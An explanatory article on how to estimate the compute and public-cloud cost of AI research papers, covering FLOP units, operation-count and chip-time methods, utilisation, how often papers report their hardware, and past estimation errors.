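# How much compute AI research papers use and what it would cost on public clouds

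## What does it mean to total up the compute used in AI research?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word mostly refers to the arithmetic used to train a model and then run it. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does a task well. Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Researchers own these chips, borrow them from a university or employer, or rent them by the hour from a cloud company.

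Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. Nobody seems to have published an authoritative figure for the compute behind a year's papers, or for what it would cost at public cloud prices. Anyone estimating these figures must first choose units and decide which compute to count.

### Units

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed, and 1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs" – use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead* recommends the notation used here.

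Nvidia's H100, which analysts now use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 TFLOP/s. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak FLOPS* derives this figure from the chip's 528 "tensor cores", each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick, at 1.83 billion ticks per second. This peak applies to a 16-bit number format common in AI training. On 32-bit numbers, without the tensor cores, the same chip reaches 66.9 TFLOP/s, so an estimator who uses the peak for the wrong format can be off by a factor of about fifteen.

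Clouds usually sell compute by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU occupied for one hour. An occupied chip may do very little. While training Olmo 3, an open family of language models, the Allen Institute for AI had some GPUs that sat idle about 75% of the time during one stage, waiting for other GPUs to produce text, as Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report. The share of peak speed that a job actually achieves is its utilisation. With a utilisation of 33%, one H100 GPU-hour comes to

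989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.33 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Older work often uses the petaflop/s-day, which OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) defines as 10^15 operations per second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 10^20. One petaflop/s-day is about 74 H100 GPU-hours at 33% utilisation, or about three H100s running for a day.

The table converts some well-known amounts of compute. The estimates for AlexNet (an image-recognition network) and the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come from OpenAI. The other two figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. One is the threshold, also used in some regulation, above which Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale". The other is its estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

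| | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | H100 GPU-hours at 33% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 0.0058 | 0.4 |
| Transformer (2017) | 7.7 × 10^18 | 0.089 | 6.5 |
| "Large-scale" threshold | 10^23 | 1,160 | 85,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | 430 million |

The difference between speed and amount matters in practice because papers describe their hardware more often than how long it ran. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Among the papers with usable details, the median for 2025 was 1,248 TFLOP/s of combined peak speed, a little more than one H100. At 33% utilisation, that hardware does about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and about 10^21 in a month. The published figure is consistent with either total,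 so the paper calls its measure reported capability and does not treat it as consumption.

### Three different totals

"The compute used in AI research" can mean the compute for the runs that papers report, all the compute that research uses, or, loosely, all the compute in the AI industry. These totals can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Reported runs are the ones that authors describe in print, above all the final training run, which produced the model in the paper. Research compute also takes in the failed runs, the searches for good settings, the side experiments and the projects that never became a paper. Olmo 3 is the clearest open example of the gap. Morrison and colleagues count 1.49 million GPU-hours in the final runs and 6.85 million in development, so that 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours would be invisible to a reader who knew only about the final runs. (They list separately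 another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip, which made synthetic training data.)

All AI compute also includes inference, the work of answering users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs made up only 9.6% of the $5 billion, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). OpenAI's total for 2024 is therefore roughly $0.5 billion for final training runs alone, $5 billion for all research and development, or $7 billion with inference included. The underlying numbers come from press reports on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The proportions had shifted by 2025, when OpenAI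 was dividing its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the AI hardware operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the combined speed of 16 million H100s. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of that capacity. Much of the rest served cloud customers and recommender systems, the software that picks posts and advertisements for social media feeds. All the hardware together could deliver the 8.34 million GPU-hours of Olmo 3 in about half an hour. Chip sales and data-centre spending therefore set only a very high upper limit on research compute. That limit keeps rising, as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch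 AI's *Data Insights*.

### The equation

To get from single papers to a sum of money, an estimator can multiply four terms:

**total cost = number of papers × average compute per paper × factor for unreported work × price per unit of compute**

The result is in dollars if compute is measured in GPU-hours and the price in dollars per GPU-hour. The first two terms give the total compute for reported runs, and the third converts that total into research compute.

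The number of papers is hard to know because it depends on what counts as an AI paper and whether rejected work is included. NeurIPS (2025), the largest machine-learning conference, received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. The rejected papers used compute too, but many will be resubmitted to another conference, and a careless count would include them twice. In a rare attempt to cover a whole conference, *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) estimates 782.5 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions for the experiments behind RecSys 2023, a conference on recommender systems. The estimate covers all 269 submissions, not just the 47 accepted papers.

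At the emission factor used there, 782.5 tonnes corresponds to about 1.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Morrison and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours. The two estimates differ in what they include, but one model family apparently used several times as much energy as an entire conference. Compute has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large projects make up much of the sum, so the average depends on whether the sample happens to include them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs per paper and a mean of 46. The mean is the right number to multiply by the number of papers, but it is less stable than the median, and only 16.5% of the papers gave a GPU count.

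Unreported work is hard to measure. The Olmo 3 figures imply a factor of 5.6 and Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI implies a factor of about ten, but neither is an ordinary university project. Leaving out small debugging jobs probably makes little difference. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, runs of less than one GPU-day made up 42% of all runs but a negligible part of the compute. Omissions by big projects matter more because those projects use most of the compute. If large projects leave out a bigger share than small ones, a factor that averages all papers equally would give the wrong total.

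The price is hard to determine because clouds charge different rates for the same chip, depending on how long the customer commits and whether the provider may interrupt the job. Many researchers pay none of these rates because they use machines their institution bought years ago. A total at public prices is therefore what it would cost to rent the same compute today, which may be very different from what was actually spent.

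Compute estimates given in FLOP have to be converted to GPU-hours before they can be priced. Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by the product of the chip's peak speed, the utilisation and 3,600 seconds, then multiply the resulting GPU-hours by the hourly price. For most training, they assume a utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, one petaflop/s-day costs from about $100 to about $490.

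Errors in the four terms also multiply. If each term is off by a factor of two and all the errors point the same way, the total is off by a factor of sixteen. If the errors are independent, a factor of about four is more typical.

### Where the practice came from

Outsiders' estimates of this kind go back largely to OpenAI's analysis of May 2018. OpenAI picked 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. It worked out the compute for each by counting the operations in the model or from the number of chips and the training time. It checked most of the figures with the researchers concerned and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Compute per result grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in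 Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

Within weeks, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked what would follow if the largest experiments kept growing at that rate. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend predicted about ten. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used data on 123 milestone systems to estimate a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022, with a separate and apparently slower trend for the very largest models. They attributed the earlier disagreement to small samples and to fitting one line to two groups of models. Their dataset grew into Epoch AI's database, which held 3,545 models in June 2026.

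None of this was meant to total the compute used across the literature. OpenAI wanted the compute of a single model because it expected that number to track how powerful the best models are, and it distinguished this from "total bulk compute". An appendix lists important papers that used very little compute, which OpenAI left out of its trend. The paper that introduced the Transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and the one that introduced the Adam optimizer, a standard training method, used less than 0.0007. Epoch AI's database is similarly selective. The rules in *Inclusion* give preference to the version of a model that used the most compute, and one example of work to leave out is a paper that studied scaling with small models playing board games.

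Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for 2025, compared with a literature of a quarter of a million papers a year, and warns that the list is not a census. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models and universities produced one. The list also includes several very large models from firms that no longer disclose how long they trained or on how much data, so their compute belongs in the industry's total but hardly in that of published research. A list of the largest published runs could still cover most of the compute used in published research. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers each year accounted for 84–90% of the reported capability. Actual compute use seems likely to be at least as concentrated, though hardware counts cannot prove it.

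### Who wants the total

Forecasters of AI progress want this total because compute is one of the few inputs to research that anyone can count. Sevilla and colleagues treat compute as a measurable stand-in for progress in the field. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from others can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A forecast of how fast followers catch up therefore has to count the compute used for research as well as for the final runs.

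In an addendum to its analysis, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive, and Hao and colleagues call for shared, affordable computing for researchers who lack it. To decide how large a public cluster should be, a government would have to know how much compute academics use now, including for experiments they leave out of their papers, and how much it would cost to rent the same amount.

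Policymakers considering limits or disclosure rules need to know how compute is distributed across projects as well as the total. A compute cap, a legal limit on the compute or hardware a project may use, would stop a few papers and not affect most. Its effect depends on how many projects exceed the cap and their share of total compute. Hao and colleagues found that conferences that require authors to report their hardware tend to get more complete answers. Morrison and colleagues want reporting standards to cover development as well as the final run.

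## How is the compute behind one paper worked out?

When a paper does not state its compute in FLOP, an outsider can estimate it in two ways. One is to count the operations in training from the model's size and the amount of data. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed. OpenAI used both in its 2018 analysis, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains them step by step.

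### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, and a simple rule gives the compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the sum of three calculations that each take about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The first is the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The program multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The other two calculations make up the backward pass. One works out how the model's error would change if each parameter changed. The other works out how the error would change if the input to each layer changed, which the program uses to do the same calculations for the layer before.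 Updating the parameters adds negligible compute per token because the program usually does it only once for a large batch of tokens.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the rule gives

6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. The token count has to include repeats. A model that reads a dataset of 5 billion tokens four times needs the same compute, and an estimator who uses only the size of the dataset will be too low by a factor of four.

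The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The compute this takes depends on the length of the text. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 20 layers, each 2,048 values wide, the formula in Epoch AI's guide shows attention adding about 17% to the total if the model processes 2,048 tokens at a time. At 32,768 tokens, attention takes 2.7 times as much compute as everything the rule counts. Programs that skip comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not need, roughly halve both figures.

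Some programs save memory by throwing away intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. The chips then do about 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6. Estimators usually leave this extra work out of the operation count.

Other kinds of network need a different count. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same few parameters at thousands of positions in a picture, so it does far more than 2 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI recommends counting two operations per connection instead.

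This calculation is easy to get wrong, and a worked example in Epoch AI's guide contains an error. The example's convolutional layer applies 2,000 weights at 40,000 positions, so one forward pass should take 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP. The guide gives 1.0 × 10^12 because the example squares the image's height and width and omits the filter size, contrary to the formula in the guide's table. With the correct figure, training the whole network takes about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 700 times less than the guide's 7.9 × 10^18.

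The guide's other example, the original Transformer, comes out at 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, about 10% below OpenAI's figure.

### Multiplying chips by time

If a paper names its chips and says how long they ran, the estimator can use

**training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation**

Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, eight A100s do about 10^15 FLOP/s in total, so they would take about 120,000 seconds to train the 1-billion-parameter model. That is about 33 hours, or 267 GPU-hours. The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who reads that a group used eight A100s for 33 hours can assume 40% utilisation and work out that the training took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

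The weak point is the 40%, which papers often leave out. The table shows what happens to the example at other values.

| Utilisation | Compute implied by 267 A100 GPU-hours | A100 GPU-hours needed for 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 1,068 |
| 25% | 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP | 427 |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 267 |
| 62% | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 172 |

All of these values come from Epoch AI's guide, whose evidence on utilisation is several years old. The 10% is a subjective estimate for people who do not try hard to optimise, and 62% is the best reported result for GSPMD, a Google system for spreading training over many chips. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft trying to maximise utilisation reached 43–52% on large language models. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. These figures may be too high for university work,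 since a couple of PhD students told Epoch AI that they more or less just start training and wait.

Utilisation is low mainly because chips can calculate faster than they can fetch numbers from memory or exchange them with other chips. A model that needs more operations can therefore take less time to run. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) cites an automated search that found faster models that used 2.4 times as many FLOP. A paper can mislead readers if it quotes the "GPU utilisation" from Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, which is the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. That number can be close to 100% while the chip works at a fifth of its peak speed.

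If a paper gives enough detail for both methods, an estimator can work out the utilisation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Patterson and colleagues, the training used 405 chip-years on Nvidia V100s. At their peak speed of 125 TFLOP/s, the chips could have done 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the utilisation was about 20%. Epoch AI's guide lists 25% for the same model, which would raise the hardware estimate to 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in such estimates.

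For a total in dollars, an estimator who knows the GPU-hours can price them directly and does not need a utilisation figure.

### Choosing the peak speed

Like the H100, the A100 has more than one published peak speed. Nvidia lists 19.5 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 for 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores, and 624 for the same 16-bit arithmetic with "sparsity". The last figure assumes the program can skip half of the model's weights because they are zero in a regular pattern. Epoch AI considers that figure relevant only to running a finished model. The 267 GPU-hours in the example come to 7.5 × 10^18, 1.2 × 10^20 or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, depending on which peak speed the estimator uses.

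When a paper does not name its number format, Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 32-bit for work from before 2019 and the fastest suitable format for large models from companies. If the paper does not name the chip either, the guide substitutes the average speed of chips that other papers used that year. Those averages come from only 35 publications, and for 2021 the 16-bit average is almost six times the 32-bit one. Operation counts can also be off, because some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result. Epoch AI also warns that profilers, the programs that count operations automatically, can be very inaccurate and ignore some operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that for some older models the relevant operations were on integers, and Epoch AI's database reports those instead of floating-point operations.

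### Models and projects that do not fit

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. GLaM, a Google language model from 2021, has about seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, but no more than 95 billion of them, or 8%, are active for each token. Putting all the parameters into the rule would overstate GLaM's compute about twelvefold. Based on its active parameters, GLaM needs only about half as much compute per token as GPT-3. Many papers and announcements headline the total parameter count, and some developers disclose neither the total nor the active count.

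Instead of training a model from scratch, many academic projects fine-tune one, which means training another group's model a little more. For these projects, the estimator should count only the new tokens. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about nine A100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. If the original developer used 2 trillion tokens, the original training took 20,000 times as much compute. The estimator should count that compute once, under the developer, however many later papers build on the model. Some researchers freeze the original parameters and train only a small addition. The program can then skip one of the two backward-pass calculations for the frozen parameters, so the 6 in the rule falls to about 4.

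The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to work out. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so the total is about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token if training uses every answer once. But the number of tokens depends on how much the model writes, which authors may not record. If a 1-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers to each of 10,000 problems, the run takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP when the answers average 2,000 tokens, and at least four times as much when they average 8,000. The grader may be another large model that uses compute too. Utilisation is also especially hard to estimate, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. For reinforcement learning, GPU-hours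 are therefore a much better starting point than an operation count.

For some papers, researchers send questions to a commercial model through an interface and study the replies, without access to the chips it runs on. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, but companies usually keep the number of parameters secret. Processing 100 million tokens would take 10^19 FLOP with 50 billion active parameters and 10^20 with 500 billion. The larger figure is close to the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model in the example. For an estimate in dollars, the researchers' bill may be a better guide, although it also covers the company's other costs and its profit.

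### How wrong outside estimates have been

The best-documented mistake concerns the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer that Google researchers found in 2019 by using a program to search possible designs. Emma Strubell and colleagues, then at the University of Massachusetts, estimated that the search emitted the equivalent of 284 tonnes of CO2. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google and had access to its records, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

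Assumptions about the equipment accounted for a factor of about 5 in the error. Google had not published the energy use, so Strubell and colleagues assumed an older type of GPU in an average data centre with average electricity. Google had used its own, more efficient chips (TPUs) in an efficient data centre with cleaner power. The rest of the error, a factor of 18.7, came from the estimate of compute. Google had tested designs on a small task that needed little compute and scaled up only the best ones, but Strubell and colleagues assumed that it had tested every design at full size. Patterson and colleagues note that the original paper described the procedure only "subtly", and they call the faulty estimates understandable because outsiders had no access to Google's internal information.

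Other authors then made the error much larger by mistaking the search for the training of the model. Researchers had to do the search only once, and it caused about 1,350 times the emissions of a training run. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes, yet some readers came to believe that training an Evolved Transformer took more than 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars.

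Patterson and colleagues summarise this by saying that published estimates have been off by 100 to 100,000 times. Both ends of that range come from this one search, so it is a poor guide to the typical error, but it is still a useful warning for anyone totalling compute. Without the part due to equipment and electricity, the two remaining mistakes multiply to a roughly 25,000-fold error in FLOP. Both happened because people misunderstood what the researchers had run, not because of utilisation or peak speeds.

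In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of the company's commercial Claude models have also typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

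In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of this kind, explained how he was revising his own. He had guessed that some of the Claude Opus models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This matches a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov's new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7.3 × 10^25, or a quarter as much. Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because he assumes that a larger model is trained on proportionally more data. He infers the size partly from what Anthropic would need to earn from running the model, so he also had to lower the utilisation he assumed, from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. He also now thinks Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

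The new figure is still a guess, adjusted to fit under Anthropic's ceiling. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and Nesov expects that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling also isn't enough to work out how far off the estimate for any one model was.

In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an estimate labeled "Confident" is meant to be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. These labels now stand for 90% confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten, even if Epoch AI judges its uncertainty well. A "Confident" estimate of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP for the example model would have a range of 4 × 10^19 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

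Errors of this size partly cancel when an estimator adds up many papers of similar size, but only if the errors are independent, which they often are not. If the estimator assumes 40% utilisation for every university project and the real average is 20%, estimates based on GPU-hours will be about twice too high on average, however many papers are added.

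## What do AI papers and their authors report about compute?

Most papers leave out the type of chip, the number of chips or the running time, so outsiders cannot work out the compute from the hardware without guessing. Two research groups used language models to search thousands of conference papers and measure how often this happens, and one group also asked the authors.

### How often papers give the details

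Hao and colleagues studied foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. They started with 34,828 papers accepted by eight machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2024, and kept the 5,889 that had a phrase such as "foundation model" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They added rejected and withdrawn papers from ICLR, the only one of the eight that makes them public, and removed any that also appeared elsewhere in the collection, for a total of 6,517 papers. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract the number and type of GPUs, the running time and other details from the PDFs.

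By this method, only 16.5% of the papers gave a number of GPUs and 12.9% gave a running time. The study gives two different figures for the share that named a type of GPU, 24.2% and 16.8%, and does not explain the difference.

In late 2024, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about the compute used for 312 papers. The authors could give the number of GPUs for 288 of the papers, the GPU type for 292 and the running time for 281. They volunteered in response to university mailing lists and social media posts and received a $20 gift card, so they may not be typical.

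Two researchers also checked the 312 papers for the same details, but the published account of this check contains a mistake. It states that 172 papers "contained" the number of GPUs, 141 the type and 249 the hours, and gives missing rates of 59.7%, 48.3% and 88.6%. These must be the numbers of papers that lacked the information, because 172 is 59.7% of 288, 141 is 48.3% of 292, and 249 is 88.6% of 281. The account also mentions that GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in 116 papers, which is 288 minus 172. The table shows the corrected figures.

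| | Papers whose authors knew it | Papers that left it out | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 (59.7%) | 116 (40.3%) |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 (48.3%) | 151 (51.7%) |
| GPU hours | 281 | 249 (88.6%) | 32 (11.4%) |

Only about one in nine papers states its running time, although the original wording, read literally, means that nearly nine in ten do.

The 40.3% may be too low. Elsewhere, Hao and colleagues compare the authors' answers with the PDFs for 140 papers that gave a number of GPUs, so people may have found some numbers that the software missed. Including those would raise the share to 49%.

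Both figures are far above the 16.5% for the full collection, partly because the survey percentages leave out papers whose authors did not give a number of GPUs, while the full collection includes papers that used no GPUs of their own. Volunteers may also be more careful than average about reporting. Only 122 of the 312 papers were in the original collection.

Chen and colleagues found higher reporting rates in a narrower field, language processing. They examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences between 2020 and 2025. They could identify at least one GPU model in 49.6% of the papers, and both a model and a number of GPUs in 38.5%.

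They also tested their method more thoroughly. They labelled 400 papers by hand. Two people independently labelled 120 of these and agreed on the number of GPUs in 87.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues then compared four language models with the human labels and chose DeepSeek-v3.2, which was nearly as accurate as the best of them and cheaper. It found 89% of the GPU records in the human labels, with the right GPU model and number, and 86.5% of the records it produced were correct. The test papers came mainly from EMNLP 2025, and their authors had indicated where they described their computing. Accuracy may be lower on older papers that describe it less clearly.

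GPT-4o mini, the model Hao and colleagues used, was one of the four tested and found 80% of the records. If it also missed a fifth of the GPU numbers in the larger study, the true reporting rate there would be about 21% instead of 16.5%, still well below 38.5%. The way each group used its model may explain more of the gap. Hao and colleagues requested 18 pieces of information about each paper in one prompt. Chen and colleagues requested only the hardware, from passages of 3,000 characters, after removing the introduction and the discussion of earlier work. The two studies also cover different mixes of conferences and years. Until someone runs both methods on the same papers, the share of papers that report their GPUs will remain uncertain by about a factor of two.

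### A few papers with most of the hardware

The mean of 46.4 GPUs per paper that Hao and colleagues found, already far above the median of four, has a standard deviation of 933. That is twenty times the mean itself. If 16.5% of the 6,517 papers gave a number, that is about 1,076 papers, and the standard error of the mean (the typical error due to chance in which papers the sample includes) is

933 / √1,076 ≈ 28 GPUs.

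The usual 95% range, two standard errors either way, would run from about −10 to 103 GPUs. A GPU count can't be negative, so this formula works badly for data this skewed.

The published figures also reveal something about the largest paper. In any list of positive numbers, the sum of the squares can be no larger than the sum of the numbers multiplied by the largest one. The largest number of GPUs must therefore be at least

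(933² + 46.4²) / 46.4 ≈ 18,800.

That is more than the 16,000 A100s in Meta's Research SuperCluster, the largest A100 system listed in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026). One of the papers may have used a cluster that large, or the software may have made a mistake, such as recording GPU-hours as a number of GPUs. The GPU counts for the 1,076 papers would add up to about 50,000, so this one entry would make up at least 38% of the total. Without it, the mean would fall from 46 GPUs per paper to below 30.

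An estimate that multiplies this mean by the number of papers therefore depends heavily on a single entry. Checking the twenty largest entries by hand would probably improve it more than collecting another thousand papers.

The reported capability calculated by Chen and colleagues also reflects chip speed, and covers only the largest setup in each paper. Its median rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 TFLOP/s in 2025, the speed of four A100s. This nearly 14-fold increase came mainly from newer chips and moderately sized setups. The share of papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, but even in 2025 only 11.7% used nine or more.

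The top fifth of papers had 84–90% of the total capability, so the average paper in that group had 21 to 36 times as much as the average paper in the rest. An estimate of the total that left out every paper outside the top fifth would be only 10–16% too low, while one that missed half of the capability in the top fifth would be more than 40% too low.

The average also depends on which kinds of paper the sample includes. In Hao and colleagues' data, 13% of papers were mainly about pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, and these used significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running existing models. Chen and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author had 85% more capability than other papers of the same year, conference and topic. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academia, but they classified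 papers by the senior author alone. They could therefore count a paper by a professor and three company researchers as academic, while Chen and colleagues could count it as industry research.

Papers in less selective venues seem to involve less hardware. Chen and colleagues also collected 9,917 papers from "Findings", where the same conferences publish papers that did not make the main programme. These had a median of two GPUs, compared with four in the main programme. At ICLR, Hao and colleagues found that rejected papers had fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, though the distributions were very similar and the sample was small. Applying an average from leading conferences to the whole AI literature would therefore probably overestimate the total.

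### Hardware without running time

Neither group measured how much compute the papers used. Chen and colleagues considered estimating it but decided that the papers contained too little information. They checked 240 papers that mentioned GPUs, 15 from each of 16 combinations of conference and year. Only 92 (38%) gave any indication of how much the GPUs were used, such as the running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens. These details usually varied too much to convert into GPU-hours without further assumptions.

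Only about half of the papers in the full dataset named a GPU model, so perhaps one in five gives any such clue. The share that gives all three of the chip, the number of chips and the running time must be even smaller.

The survey gives an idea of how wide the range could be. The median project took 123 days from start to finish. If a project kept four GPUs busy for all of that time, it would use

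4 × 123 × 24 ≈ 11,800 GPU-hours.

That is about 60 times as much as if the project used the same GPUs for one weekend. The range is even wider if a project used more chips than its paper reported, and authors said this was true of 46% of the 140 papers compared.

Big projects may also run for longer. If so, compute is more concentrated in the top fifth than capability is, and assuming the same running time for every paper will underestimate the total. The survey answers could help test this, since authors gave both the number of GPUs and the hours for most of the papers.

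### Better reporting can look like growth

In Chen and colleagues' data, the share of papers that reported both the model and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. This increase alone would more than triple a simple sum of compute across the papers that report their hardware.

Suppose that 1,000 papers appear each year and each uses 500 GPU-hours, for a true annual total of 500,000. If the share of papers that report their use rises from 15% to 49%, the sum of the reported figures rises 3.3-fold, from 75,000 to 245,000 GPU-hours, even though actual use hasn't changed.

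One way to correct for this is to multiply the average compute of the papers that report their hardware by the total number of papers. In the example, this gives the right answer in both years. But it works only if the other papers use as much compute on average.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this assumption. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, they found that papers with industry authors were about as likely as others to report a GPU model and number. Reporting also did not differ significantly for international collaborations or papers from many institutions. The industry result is reassuring because papers with industry authors tend to use more hardware. But these findings do not show whether researchers who used a lot of compute are less likely to mention it than researchers from similar institutions who used little.

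Some papers don't mention GPUs because the authors didn't use any, or because they used a commercial model that ran on someone else's chips. Assigning these papers the average number of GPUs would make the total too high, but assuming that every paper without hardware details used none would make it too low. An estimator would do better to read a sample of the papers without hardware details and sort them by whether the project used local GPUs, commercial models or no large computations.

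Improved reporting can also make GPU use appear to grow when it hasn't. In one of their two samples, Chen and colleagues count one GPU, as a lower limit, when a paper names a GPU model but gives no number. About half of the papers that named a model gave no number in 2020, compared with about one in seven in 2025. If every paper that named a model had used four GPUs in both years, the average in this sample would still have risen from 2.5 to about 3.6. The median of 1,248 TFLOP/s does not have this problem, because it comes from papers that give both the model and the number of GPUs.

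Changes in who reports their hardware could explain part of the growth in median capability. The real growth was faster than the published figures if researchers with small projects began reporting only recently, and slower if researchers with large clusters did.

### Counting papers that name a chip

The State of AI Compute Index covers far more papers but records much less about each one. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, publishes the index, according to State of AI Report's *Full Reference for LLMs*. The firm works with Zeta Alpha, which searches its own index of openly available AI papers for those that mention the use of particular chips.

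Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* counted nearly 49,000 papers that named a specific AI chip in 2024, 58% more than the year before. That is roughly 19% of the 258,000 or so AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. The two collections surely differ, but the comparison suggests that most AI papers do not name their chips.

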